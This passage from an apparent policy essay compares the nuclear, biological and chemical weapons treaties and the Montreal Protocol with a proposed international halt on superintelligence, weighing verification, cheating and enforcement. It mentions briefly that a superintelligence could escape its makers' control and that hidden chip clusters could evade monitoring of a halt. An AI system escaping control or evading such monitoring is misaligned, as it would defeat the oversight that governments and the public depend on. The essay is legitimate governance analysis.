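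Bombing therefore delayed Iran's production of bomb material but left other governments knowing less about the material it already had. An attack on a data centre could have a similar result. It would destroy the chips and might stop a training run, but the developers might already have copied the partly trained model to another site. The political burden of military action may also matter to anyone planning decades of enforcement. The United States fought two campaigns in nine months against a country with no nuclear weapons and afterwards had neither inspections nor an agreement.

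### The 2026 review conference

Members of the NPT meet about every five years to review it. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed statement, the third failure in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a major obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, and Iran refused to accept it. Iran also objected that the final draft had dropped earlier language condemning the attacks on its inspected nuclear plants.

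The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026) is less alarmed in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, noting that a single regional issue deadlocked each of the last three conferences. The issue was a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction in 2015, and Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station in 2022. The members' legal duties do not depend on a joint statement, and no state has left since North Korea. But an Iranian withdrawal would do more damage, particularly if other governments concluded that giving inspectors access had not protected Iran from attack.

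### Containment and determined states

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, governments have contained a dangerous technology for decades. No new state has tested a bomb since 2006, and North Korea is the only country to have joined the treaty, left it and built a bomb. Containment has been easier because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and leave traces that inspectors can find.

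The regime limited the spread of the bomb to new countries, but the five recognised powers kept their weapons and went on improving them. An AI halt would require the countries leading in AI to stop, and the NPT is poor evidence that they would. It is better evidence for a later stage of MIRI's plan, in which the United States and China have already agreed to stop and want to keep everyone else from overtaking them. They would then have the same interest in policing others that Washington and Moscow had in 1968.

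Pakistan and North Korea, both poor countries under heavy pressure, fit the pessimists' claim that a determined state will get the bomb, but Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran still don't have it. Pessimists also risk calling a state determined only after it has succeeded. South Korea and Taiwan wanted the bomb enough to start work on it in secret, but American pressure stopped them.

Even the states that succeeded in building nuclear weapons usually took a long time. Pakistan took about fifteen years after deciding to build them in 1972, and North Korea took more than twenty from the start of work on its main reactor. Delays of that length would also be useful under an AI halt. But each new nuclear state was copying a weapon that other states already had and could use to deter it, whereas nobody else would have a superintelligence when the first one was built.

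## The bans on biological and chemical weapons

The conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) ban those weapons for every member, as a halt would ban superintelligence, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their bombs. Governments created a large inspectorate for the chemical convention but none for the biological one, which the Soviet Union violated on an enormous scale.

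### Nixon's renunciation

By 1969 the United States had spent about 25 years developing weapons that spread diseases such as anthrax. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, delivered on 25 November, President Richard Nixon (1969) renounced them all, including those meant only to incapacitate. He said that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", and he limited research to defence. He extended the renunciation to toxins, the poisons that living things make, in February 1970, and the army destroyed its stock over the next three years, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. Nixon kept the country's chemical weapons, promising only not to use them first.

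Military officials doubted that germs were useful weapons because victims take days to fall ill, the wind can change, and an epidemic may spread to the attacker's own side. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack. "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em," Nixon told an aide. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued that germ weapons were cheap enough for poor countries to copy, so a nuclear superpower had nothing to gain from proving that they worked. Nixon was also under political pressure because nerve gas from an army test in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep the year before.

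The United States gave up biological weapons that worked, though it did not need them. In Pacific trials during the 1960s, American aircraft sprayed germs that infected monkeys many miles downwind. Issues in Science and Technology points out that Nixon ended the programme just when it had finally succeeded, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep some capability.

### What the 1972 convention forbids

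Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning chemical weapons at the same time, but dropped this demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes (quoted in Giordano 2025, *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*). They must also destroy any such stocks they already have. Because the ban is defined by purpose rather than by a list of germs, it covers organisms that nobody could make in 1972. But it is hard to tell from a laboratory's equipment whether the laboratory is breaking the ban. A member may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, and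 it may grow bacteria in the same tanks it would use to make a weapon. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, notes that restrictions on breweries were even considered in some early proposals.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of violating it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto. Russia made the only formal complaint, in 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine of running military biological laboratories, and only China voted with Russia.

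In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), Nixon promised to seek "necessary safeguards" in the British draft treaty. His government did not insist on them. It expected the Soviet Union to refuse inspections and did not greatly fear a Soviet germ attack. British officials had also said that verification was not technically possible. Nixon privately called the result a "jackass treaty".

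### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and began greatly expanding its biological weapons programme the following year. It set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and drugs. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, later said that Biopreparat employed about 30,000 people and the whole Soviet programme about 60,000, far more than the American programme ever had. One of its factories, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tons of anthrax agent in less than a year if war had come. Other scientists worked on plague and smallpox, and tried to make antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

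On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak and raised it with Moscow in 1980 but could not prove it, and some respected scientists, including Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. Meselson led a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. They mapped where the victims had been and found almost all of them in a narrow strip stretching about 4 km downwind from the laboratory.

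Western governments learned what Biopreparat was from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but their hosts obstructed them and denied that there was a weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and banned it, and Alibek left for the United States later that year. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit any non-military biological site, but talks on visits to military sites broke down in the mid-1990s. The United States still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

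Former participants have given several reasons for the cheating. The biologist Igor Domaradsky wrote that a leading academician, Yuri Ovchinnikov, persuaded the government that genetic engineering would produce new kinds of weapon and that Soviet science was falling behind. A military programme was also a good way for biologists to get money. In interviews after the Cold War, some others recalled intelligence officers telling them that the Americans were probably cheating too, since a treaty without verification otherwise made no sense. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret programme. Alibek visited the old American sites in December 1991 and concluded that there was no such programme.

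The lack of inspectors therefore hid Soviet cheating and also left Soviet officials unable to check their belief that the Americans were cheating, which gave them an excuse to cheat. A government that signed an AI halt without verification could likewise assume that its rivals' laboratories were still developing AI, and use that to justify doing the same.

The Soviet program also casts doubt on MIRI's reliance on whistleblowers to find small clusters of AI chips. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, yet it took about fifteen years for one of its senior scientists to defect to the West. A secret AI project would need far fewer staff. An American or British company would find such a secret harder to keep than the Soviet state did, but MIRI's plan would also have to work in authoritarian countries.

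### The inspection protocol of 2001

After Yeltsin's admission, the convention's members tried to add inspections to it. They started negotiating a protocol in 1995 and had a draft of about 200 pages by 2001. The draft would have required members to declare their biological defence programmes and certain laboratories and vaccine plants. An international body would have made short visits to declared sites, chosen partly at random, and could have investigated suspected sites.

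In July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected the draft protocol. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the administration doubted that anyone could verify compliance and worried about the effect on defensive research and confidential business information. Democracy Now!'s *Confidential Bush Administration Review Urges Scrapping* reported that drug and biotechnology companies were among the protocol's most powerful opponents, because visiting inspectors might expose trade secrets. The Pentagon also wanted limits on inspections of its own biological defence sites.

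Some of those sites held secrets. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon planned to make a more potent strain of anthrax, in both cases to study the threat. The administration considered this work legal, though it would almost certainly have called the same work in Iran a weapons programme.

The American objection was partly sound. Some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible, because an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a secret weapons programme (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* adds that a laboratory can remove the evidence quickly.

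But inspectors did expose a biological weapons programme in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported almost 40 tons of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use, and that it could not account for much of the supply. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced germs for weapons. Getting this admission took four years, even though the inspectors had much greater powers than the 2001 protocol would have granted. They succeeded by comparing purchases with declared uses, as MIRI hopes to do with sales records for AI chips.

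### The working group and the American AI proposal

For two decades after 2001, the convention's members made almost no progress on verification. In 2022 they set up a working group on seven subjects, including compliance and verification, new science, and help for poorer members. The group reports to the next review conference in 2027. It decides by consensus, so any one of the 189 member states (Prior 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*) can block a decision.

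On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that ...". According to Fluegel, Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel sees the speech as a political opportunity, even if AI cannot verify compliance on its own.

The American government has not explained how the system would work. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, notes that Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject and that no policy paper followed. American officials held an event in Geneva that December. The first question on their flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?" The senior speaker, Thomas DiNanno, listed ways AI could help, such as filling in reports and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He discussed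 verification only in his last paragraph, which did not mention AI.

Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that AI could compare national reports with patents, purchases and scientific papers, and flag anything odd for human analysts, such as a laboratory that suddenly stops publishing. But in the latest year it gives figures for, only 113 members submitted the convention's annual reports, and 74 of those kept them restricted. A system relying on public information would therefore scrutinise the most open countries most closely. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) describes the use of AI to detect weapons programmes or verify compliance with the convention as largely untested.

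The diplomats have made more progress on their draft report. By the end of the working group's August 2026 session, they had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of it, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Iran and Russia had raised the main objections in recent sessions. Eleven months after Trump's speech, the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes another old dispute, between countries that want easier access to biological materials and countries that want to keep control of their exports. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

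The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged members to agree on the report that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He said the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Agreement would not change that immediately. A draft from December 2025 proposed another working group to develop verification measures, which might or might not be binding.

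The US State Department says China ran an offensive programme from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s. In 2025 it said nobody had verified that the programme had ended, according to The Washington Times (2025). China denies ever having had one.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, may not develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons. They created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague to check that members comply.

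| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1975 | 1997 |
| Members | 189 | 193 |
| Permanent staff | A small support unit | About 500 |
| Declarations | Annual reports that many members never send | Compulsory for weapons, weapons plants and much of the chemical industry |
| Routine inspections | None | Weapons stores, destruction plants and chemical factories |
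| If a member suspects another | Consultations or a complaint to the Security Council | Consultations or a challenge inspection |

Inspectors start with the declarations. The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three groups, from nerve agents with almost no civilian use to ingredients that industry uses in bulk. The checks are strictest for the nerve agents. Inspectors watched members destroy their weapons, and they still visit about 200 chemical factories in a normal year.

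Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, more than nine tenths of it in Russia and the United States. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. The United States spent roughly $40 billion and destroyed its last declared weapon on 7 July 2023, eleven years after its final deadline under the treaty. The delays came from safety problems and local opposition to incinerators. Inspectors could see that both countries were still destroying weapons. This is the clearest case of rival powers verifiably getting rid of a class of weapon, though the weapons were no longer of much military use to either.

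Challenge inspections are a less encouraging precedent. The inspected country cannot refuse one, though it can cover sensitive equipment and delay full access for several days. The OPCW's 41-member executive council can stop an inspection as an abuse only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Inspections would be much easier to block under MIRI's November draft, which lets either superpower block one.

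No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though governments have often accused one another of cheating. An inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser, and a request might expose a spy or lead the accused country to demand an inspection in return. If AI inspections also required an accusation, governments might never request them. American and Russian inspectors regularly visited missile bases under New START partly because each side had a yearly quota of inspections it could use without accusing the other of anything.

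### Breaches by Syria and Russia

In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, in the Damascus suburbs. Syria was not then a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia helped broker a deal under which Syria joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Ships took the most dangerous of them abroad for destruction in 2014.

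Syria had kept some of its chemical weapons. A sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 killed about 90 people, and the government also repeatedly dropped chlorine, a common industrial chemical that members may keep for peaceful purposes. In November 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the UN-backed investigation that had blamed Syria. Other members then voted, over Russian objections, to let the OPCW identify attackers itself. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and in 2021 members suspended Syria's right to vote. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have had links to the chemical programme, several times the number Assad had declared.

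In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed the chemical weapons it had declared. Less than six months later, attackers used a Novichok, one of a family of Soviet-designed nerve agents, to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after spraying herself with the agent from a discarded perfume bottle. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. Doctors found that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with a similar agent in 2020. The OPCW has also confirmed that samples from the front in Ukraine contained riot-control gas, which the convention bans in war. Russia denies responsibility in all these cases.

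The inspectors verified the destruction of what Russia and Syria had declared, but could not confirm that the declarations were complete. The IAEA had the same problem in Iraq before 1991. A few grams of nerve agent can kill a person but cannot win a battle, so the chemical convention can still be militarily useful even if a country hides a small amount. Whether an AI halt could still work after a similar breach depends on how much hidden computing power a dangerous system would need.

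### Why only one ban got inspectors

Timing can be only part of the reason the chemical convention has inspections and the biological one does not. Negotiators wrote the biological convention when the Soviet Union still refused inspectors. By the time they finished the chemical one, Gorbachev had let Americans live beside a Soviet missile factory and the Cold War was over. But the protocol that would have added inspections to the biological convention also had a chance in the 1990s, and it still failed.

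Chemical weapons also seemed more urgent than biological ones. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran for most of the 1980s, and killed thousands of Kurdish civilians at Halabja in 1988. Governments had seen photographs of the victims, and large stockpiles of chemical weapons still existed. Nobody had comparable evidence that biological weapons had been used recently.

Industry also responded differently to the two bans. Chemical companies did not want the public to associate them with poison gas, so they helped design the inspection rules and tested them in their own factories. Drug companies thought they had more to lose from inspections. A chemical plant can often show inspectors what goes in and comes out without revealing much, while a biotechnology firm's most valuable secret may be the organism it grows.

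Finally, the materials for chemical weapons are easier to monitor than those for biological weapons. An army needs tons of nerve agent, made from particular ingredients that inspectors can measure. Biologists can grow a dangerous quantity from a tiny sample in days or weeks, so counting what a country has on a given date reveals little.

AI shares some features with both chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors could count chips much as they count chemicals, but a finished model is more like a bacterial culture, since one stolen copy can become many. AI companies would also have reason to resist inspections, because their training methods are among their most valuable secrets. An inspection system for AI would therefore need either the companies' help or governments willing to overrule them. The Bush administration was unwilling to overrule companies that objected to biological weapons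 inspections.

### Did states ban only what they did not want?

Advocates of AI limits, such as Hunt, often point out how many countries have joined the chemical convention. The Soviet Union was building the world's largest germ weapons programme at the time of the biological convention, so that treaty is a poor example of cooperation between Cold War enemies, although some campaigners cite it as proof.

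The norm against biological weapons matters more than the signatures on the convention. CBW Events argues that germ weapons did not spread the way many people had feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. Governments that have cheated have done so secretly, and none today openly claims a right to these weapons. Secrecy makes it harder to recruit scientists, test a weapon and train soldiers to use it.

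James Lewis gives another reason why biological weapons have rarely been used. He writes that they are "easy to create, but hard to use" and may infect the attacker. He is probably right that generals have seldom wanted a weapon they cannot aim, but he overstates his case when he says that nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car. Japan spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War, and anthrax letters killed five Americans in 2001.

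Critics conclude that states ban only what they do not want. Nixon's decision fits that view well. So does the Soviet Union's conduct, because it wanted germ weapons and pursued them despite signing the ban. Syria fits too, because Assad found gas useful against rebels who could not retaliate with gas, gave up most of it only under threat of attack, and kept using the rest.

The objection goes too far if it treats what states want as fixed. The United States was still making new nerve gas shells in the late 1980s, but in 1990 it agreed with the Soviet Union to stop production and destroy most of both stockpiles. Each found the weapons easier to give up once it knew the other was doing the same. Long periods without use also leave armies with fewer officers who know how to fight with a weapon and want to keep it. Treaties can therefore help reduce demand, though these cases give little reason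 to think they can do so quickly or when a government sees a large advantage in the weapon.

Lewis, writing about proposals to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons, says that any agreement on AI requires the parties to share a sense of the danger and agree that it needs action, and that there must not be too many parties. He thinks Russia and China are unwilling to discuss AI risks seriously, and suspects that China might enter negotiations mainly to slow the United States down.

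The history of the two conventions supports his first condition better than his third. In 1972 Nixon thought germ weapons had little value, while Soviet leaders would soon decide they were very valuable. Both governments signed anyway, which suggests that a shared view of the danger matters even more for keeping a treaty than for reaching one. The third condition is doubtful because dozens of countries negotiated the chemical convention, which has much stricter inspections than the biological one, although a deal between Washington and Moscow helped.

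Verification is also hard without a country's consent. Lewis gives the example of the American attack on a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998. Lewis calls this a biological weapons case, but the United States relied partly on a soil sample that it said contained an ingredient of nerve gas, which is a chemical weapon. It never produced convincing public evidence that the factory had made nerve gas.

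MIRI wants leaders to see superintelligence much as Nixon saw germ warfare, as something that could escape its makers' control and do them no good. Nixon could give up biological weapons unilaterally because he had nuclear weapons to fall back on. A government that gave up superintelligence would have no such protection against a rival that kept working on it, so it would have far more reason than Nixon to insist on inspectors.

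## The Montreal Protocol and the end of ozone-destroying chemicals

The chemical industry helped governments ban chemical weapons, which by then earned it very little. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were much harder to give up because companies sold them worldwide for everyday uses. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, first cut their production and then nearly ended it. Every country has ratified the protocol, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025).

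### From refrigerators to the ozone hole

American chemists developed CFCs around 1930 to replace the toxic or flammable gases in refrigerators. CFCs are cheap, do not burn and are barely poisonous, so companies later used them in aerosol sprays, insulating foam, air conditioners and solvents too.

Their stability turned out to be the problem. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they last for decades and drift up to the stratosphere, where a layer of ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. There the ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in a cycle:

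Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again. One atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before some other reaction removes it.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published their prediction that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy ozone in June 1974. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, called the theory unproven and promised to stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs were harmful. American shoppers began avoiding aerosol sprays, and the United States banned CFCs in most sprays in 1978. But other uses of CFCs kept growing. When new calculations in the early 1980s predicted smaller ozone losses, DuPont cut back its search for substitutes.

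In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. No model had predicted this. Scientists later worked out how it happened (NOAA 2026). A ring of winter winds called the polar vortex traps air over Antarctica, where it becomes cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles then let chlorine destroy far more ozone than it otherwise would.

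### Montreal and DuPont

In March 1985, governments agreed in Vienna to cooperate on ozone research, but not to cut CFCs. The United States pressed for deep cuts, while the European Community, whose companies exported a large share of their output, preferred a cap on production capacity. In Montreal on 16 September 1987, they agreed to halve CFC production and consumption. The Soviet Union also signed, after winning a clause that let it finish factories already in its five-year plan.

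| Meeting | CFC limits for richer countries | For developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at 1986 levels from 1989, a 20% cut from 1993, a 50% cut from 1998 | The same steps ten years later |
| London, 1990 | Complete end by 2000 | Complete end by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Complete end by 1996 | Unchanged |

Scientists were still arguing about what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, so the negotiators did not base the first cuts on it. In the month the protocol was signed, an American research aircraft flew into the hole and measured low ozone where chlorine monoxide was high. The scientists announced these findings two weeks after the signing.

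DuPont accepted the idea of international limits in 1986 and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation made them worth developing. But on 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a NASA panel reported that ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere, where most people live. On 24 March DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs.

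DuPont's motives are disputed. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in a 1997 article that DuPont expected to profit, since CFCs had become a low-margin commodity and it was better placed than its rivals to sell more expensive replacements. DuPont also faced a lawsuit that could have forced the American government to regulate CFCs unilaterally, whereas worldwide rules would also bind its foreign competitors. But DuPont changed its mind within three weeks, probably because of the NASA report, and the profit motive does not explain that timing.

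CFCs were also a small part of DuPont's business, bringing in about $600 million a year, or roughly 2% of its revenue. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher puts the whole CFC market at about $10 billion and compares it with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion. That exaggerates the difference because it compares the size of a market with the value of a company. Nvidia's sales in the year to January 2025 were about $130 billion, thirteen times Scher's figure for CFCs without adjusting for inflation. The more important difference is that DuPont had many other products, while several of the leading AI companies sell little besides AI.

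### How the protocol spread and tightened

The protocol limits each country's production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. It weights each chemical by how much ozone damage a tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11, so a country could decide which CFCs to cut first.

Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to comply. China and India still refused to join, arguing that richer countries had caused the damage and should pay to repair it. In London in 1990, the richer countries agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to substitutes, such as the cost of refitting a refrigerator factory. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Governments still argue over the money. Experts estimate that the fund needs between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to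 allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, nearly half of it left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the protocol.

An AI halt would probably need something similar for countries that expected to gain from AI. The bargaining would be much harder, because the cost of refitting a factory is easy to estimate, but nobody knows what a country would lose by going without more advanced AI.

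Trade restrictions gave countries another reason to join. Members could not import CFCs from non-members after 1989, or export CFCs to them after 1992. Members also stopped buying refrigerators, air conditioners and other goods containing CFCs from non-members, unless a non-member could show that it was meeting the protocol's limits. South Korea, which exported many such goods, joined in 1992. The economist Scott Barrett gives these restrictions much of the credit for the protocol's membership, because once most large markets had joined, countries lost more by staying out than by giving up CFCs.

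A ban on selling AI chips to countries outside a halt, which MIRI's draft includes, could be even more painful. Any country with a decent chemical industry could make CFCs, but Scher estimates that only about three factories in the world make the processors in advanced AI chips. The threat works best against small countries. It would have little effect on a large power that was building its own chip industry, as China is already trying to do.

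The protocol's rules for changing its limits are probably its most useful feature for designers of an AI agreement. Panels of scientists and engineers report regularly on the state of the ozone layer and on which substitutes work. Members can then tighten the limits on any chemical already covered, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus. The new limits bind all members without further ratification. Only adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each country must ratify.

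*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which an expert panel would regularly revise the limit on training compute as algorithms improve. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments will accept such a rule. But the CFC limits became easier to tighten as substitutes got better and cheaper, while a compute limit would become harder to lower because each reduction would bring more machines and people under the ban.

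### Results

World production of CFCs fell from more than a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s to almost nothing by 2010. But smugglers sold CFCs in the United States in the mid-1990s, and Russia missed its deadline. Other governments responded by helping pay to close Russia's factories, which stopped production in 2000. The Ozone Secretariat says that countries have phased out 99.5% of all the ozone-depleting substances the protocol covers.

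The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the CFCs already in the air last for a long time. According to WMO, ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen since about 2000 by about a third relative to their level before the hole appeared. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes its size to unusual weather and reports that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals were still at their peak.

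An old exemption may push those dates back. The protocol does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up to make other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that these emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the emissions and space debris could together delay recovery by up to a decade. Members put off a decision on the exemption in November 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). An AI agreement that exempted uses thought harmless at the time could have the same problem, and there would be less time to correct it.

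### The illegal CFC-11

The best-known violation involved CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers had used mainly to make insulating foam. After production ended, the only emissions should have been leaks from old foam in buildings and refrigerators, and these leaks should have shrunk every year. But from about 2013, the amount of CFC-11 in the air fell more slowly than expected.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used readings from remote monitoring stations to calculate that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. The estimate had an uncertainty of 5,000 tonnes either way, and they acknowledged that the real increase could have been as little as half that size because of changes in the stratosphere. Since countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and leaks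 from old foam could not explain the rise, they concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

The data pointed to somewhere in eastern Asia. Within weeks, journalists from *The New York Times* and investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11, mostly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

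Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues then measured how much of the increase came from China. They used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are close enough to detect pollution blown from the Chinese coast, and traced the air backwards with weather models. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), they found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, plus or minus 3,000. Most of the rise came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase, according to Chemistry World's *China identified as source of unexpected rise in CFC emissions*. Nobody has located the rest with any confidence, partly because many regions have no station nearby.

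China's government inspected foam companies, closed some illegal producers and tightened its controls. Follow-up studies in 2021 found that annual global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and that emissions from eastern China had returned to their level before the rise. Much of the illegal gas is still sealed inside foam and will leak out over decades.

The damage was fairly small. EFCTC, a European industry body, estimated that the emissions added about 1% to chlorine in the stratosphere. Rigby told Inside Climate News that they would not undo the ozone layer's recovery but could delay it if they continued (*Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant’s Mysterious Rise to East China*).

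This was a success for the ozone layer, since outsiders caught the violation and the emissions stopped, but it would be a poor result for an AI halt. The protocol has no routine inspections and depends on governments' own figures, and scientists took about five years to publish evidence that those figures were wrong. MIRI calculates that a hidden cluster of sixteen H100 chips could complete a forbidden training run in two years. The producers also seem to have been private businesses that broke Chinese law. MIRI relies on each government to police its smaller clusters, yet China, a powerful government with strict laws, failed for years to notice, or to stop, factories that were using a banned chemical by the tonne.

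Members have been slow to improve the monitoring. At their November 2026 meeting, they could not agree on new stations in the regions that lack them or on measures against illegal trade. That September, Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reported a WMO warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing. There is already another unexplained gap between measured and reported emissions. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that the protocol also controls, are well above what countries report. NRDC cites studies that attribute 20–50% of the difference to eastern and northern China.

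### Why governments could agree

Advocates of a halt can point out that governments ended production of a profitable product worldwide, that Cold War rivals took part, and that they agreed to the first cuts before anyone had proved the cause of the ozone hole. The last point helps them most, because people who doubt the danger of superintelligence often say that governments will not act on a theory. Governments did so in 1987, although they agreed only to halve production. In 1990 they agreed to end it, after scientists had shown that chlorine caused the hole and that ozone was thinning elsewhere. MIRI's proposal would need governments to agree to a full ban before any comparable evidence existed.

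Critics reply that no country gained power from CFCs, and this is the biggest weakness in the comparison with AI. A country that gave up CFCs paid somewhat more for its refrigerators but was no weaker against its neighbours. The United States even stood to gain from acting alone, because every tonne it did not release protected Americans, whatever other countries did. Barrett cites official American estimates from the time that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion. The estimated benefits, mostly from avoiding deaths from skin cancer, were about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone and $3.6 trillion if others joined.

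Even if Scher is right that a superintelligence would kill its own builders, a country that stopped AI development alone would still face the danger from systems built elsewhere. It would have good reason to want a treaty, but much less reason to go first than the United States had in 1987.

### Could narrower AI be the substitute?

Another claim by critics, that substitutes for CFCs were readily available, is only partly true. Aerosol makers could easily switch to other gases, but in 1987 no replacement was ready for sale for the CFCs in refrigerators or car air conditioners. Chemists knew of a promising candidate, HFC-134a, but had not finished testing its toxicity or worked out how to make it cheaply in bulk. Companies did that work quickly because, under the protocol, they could count on having customers.

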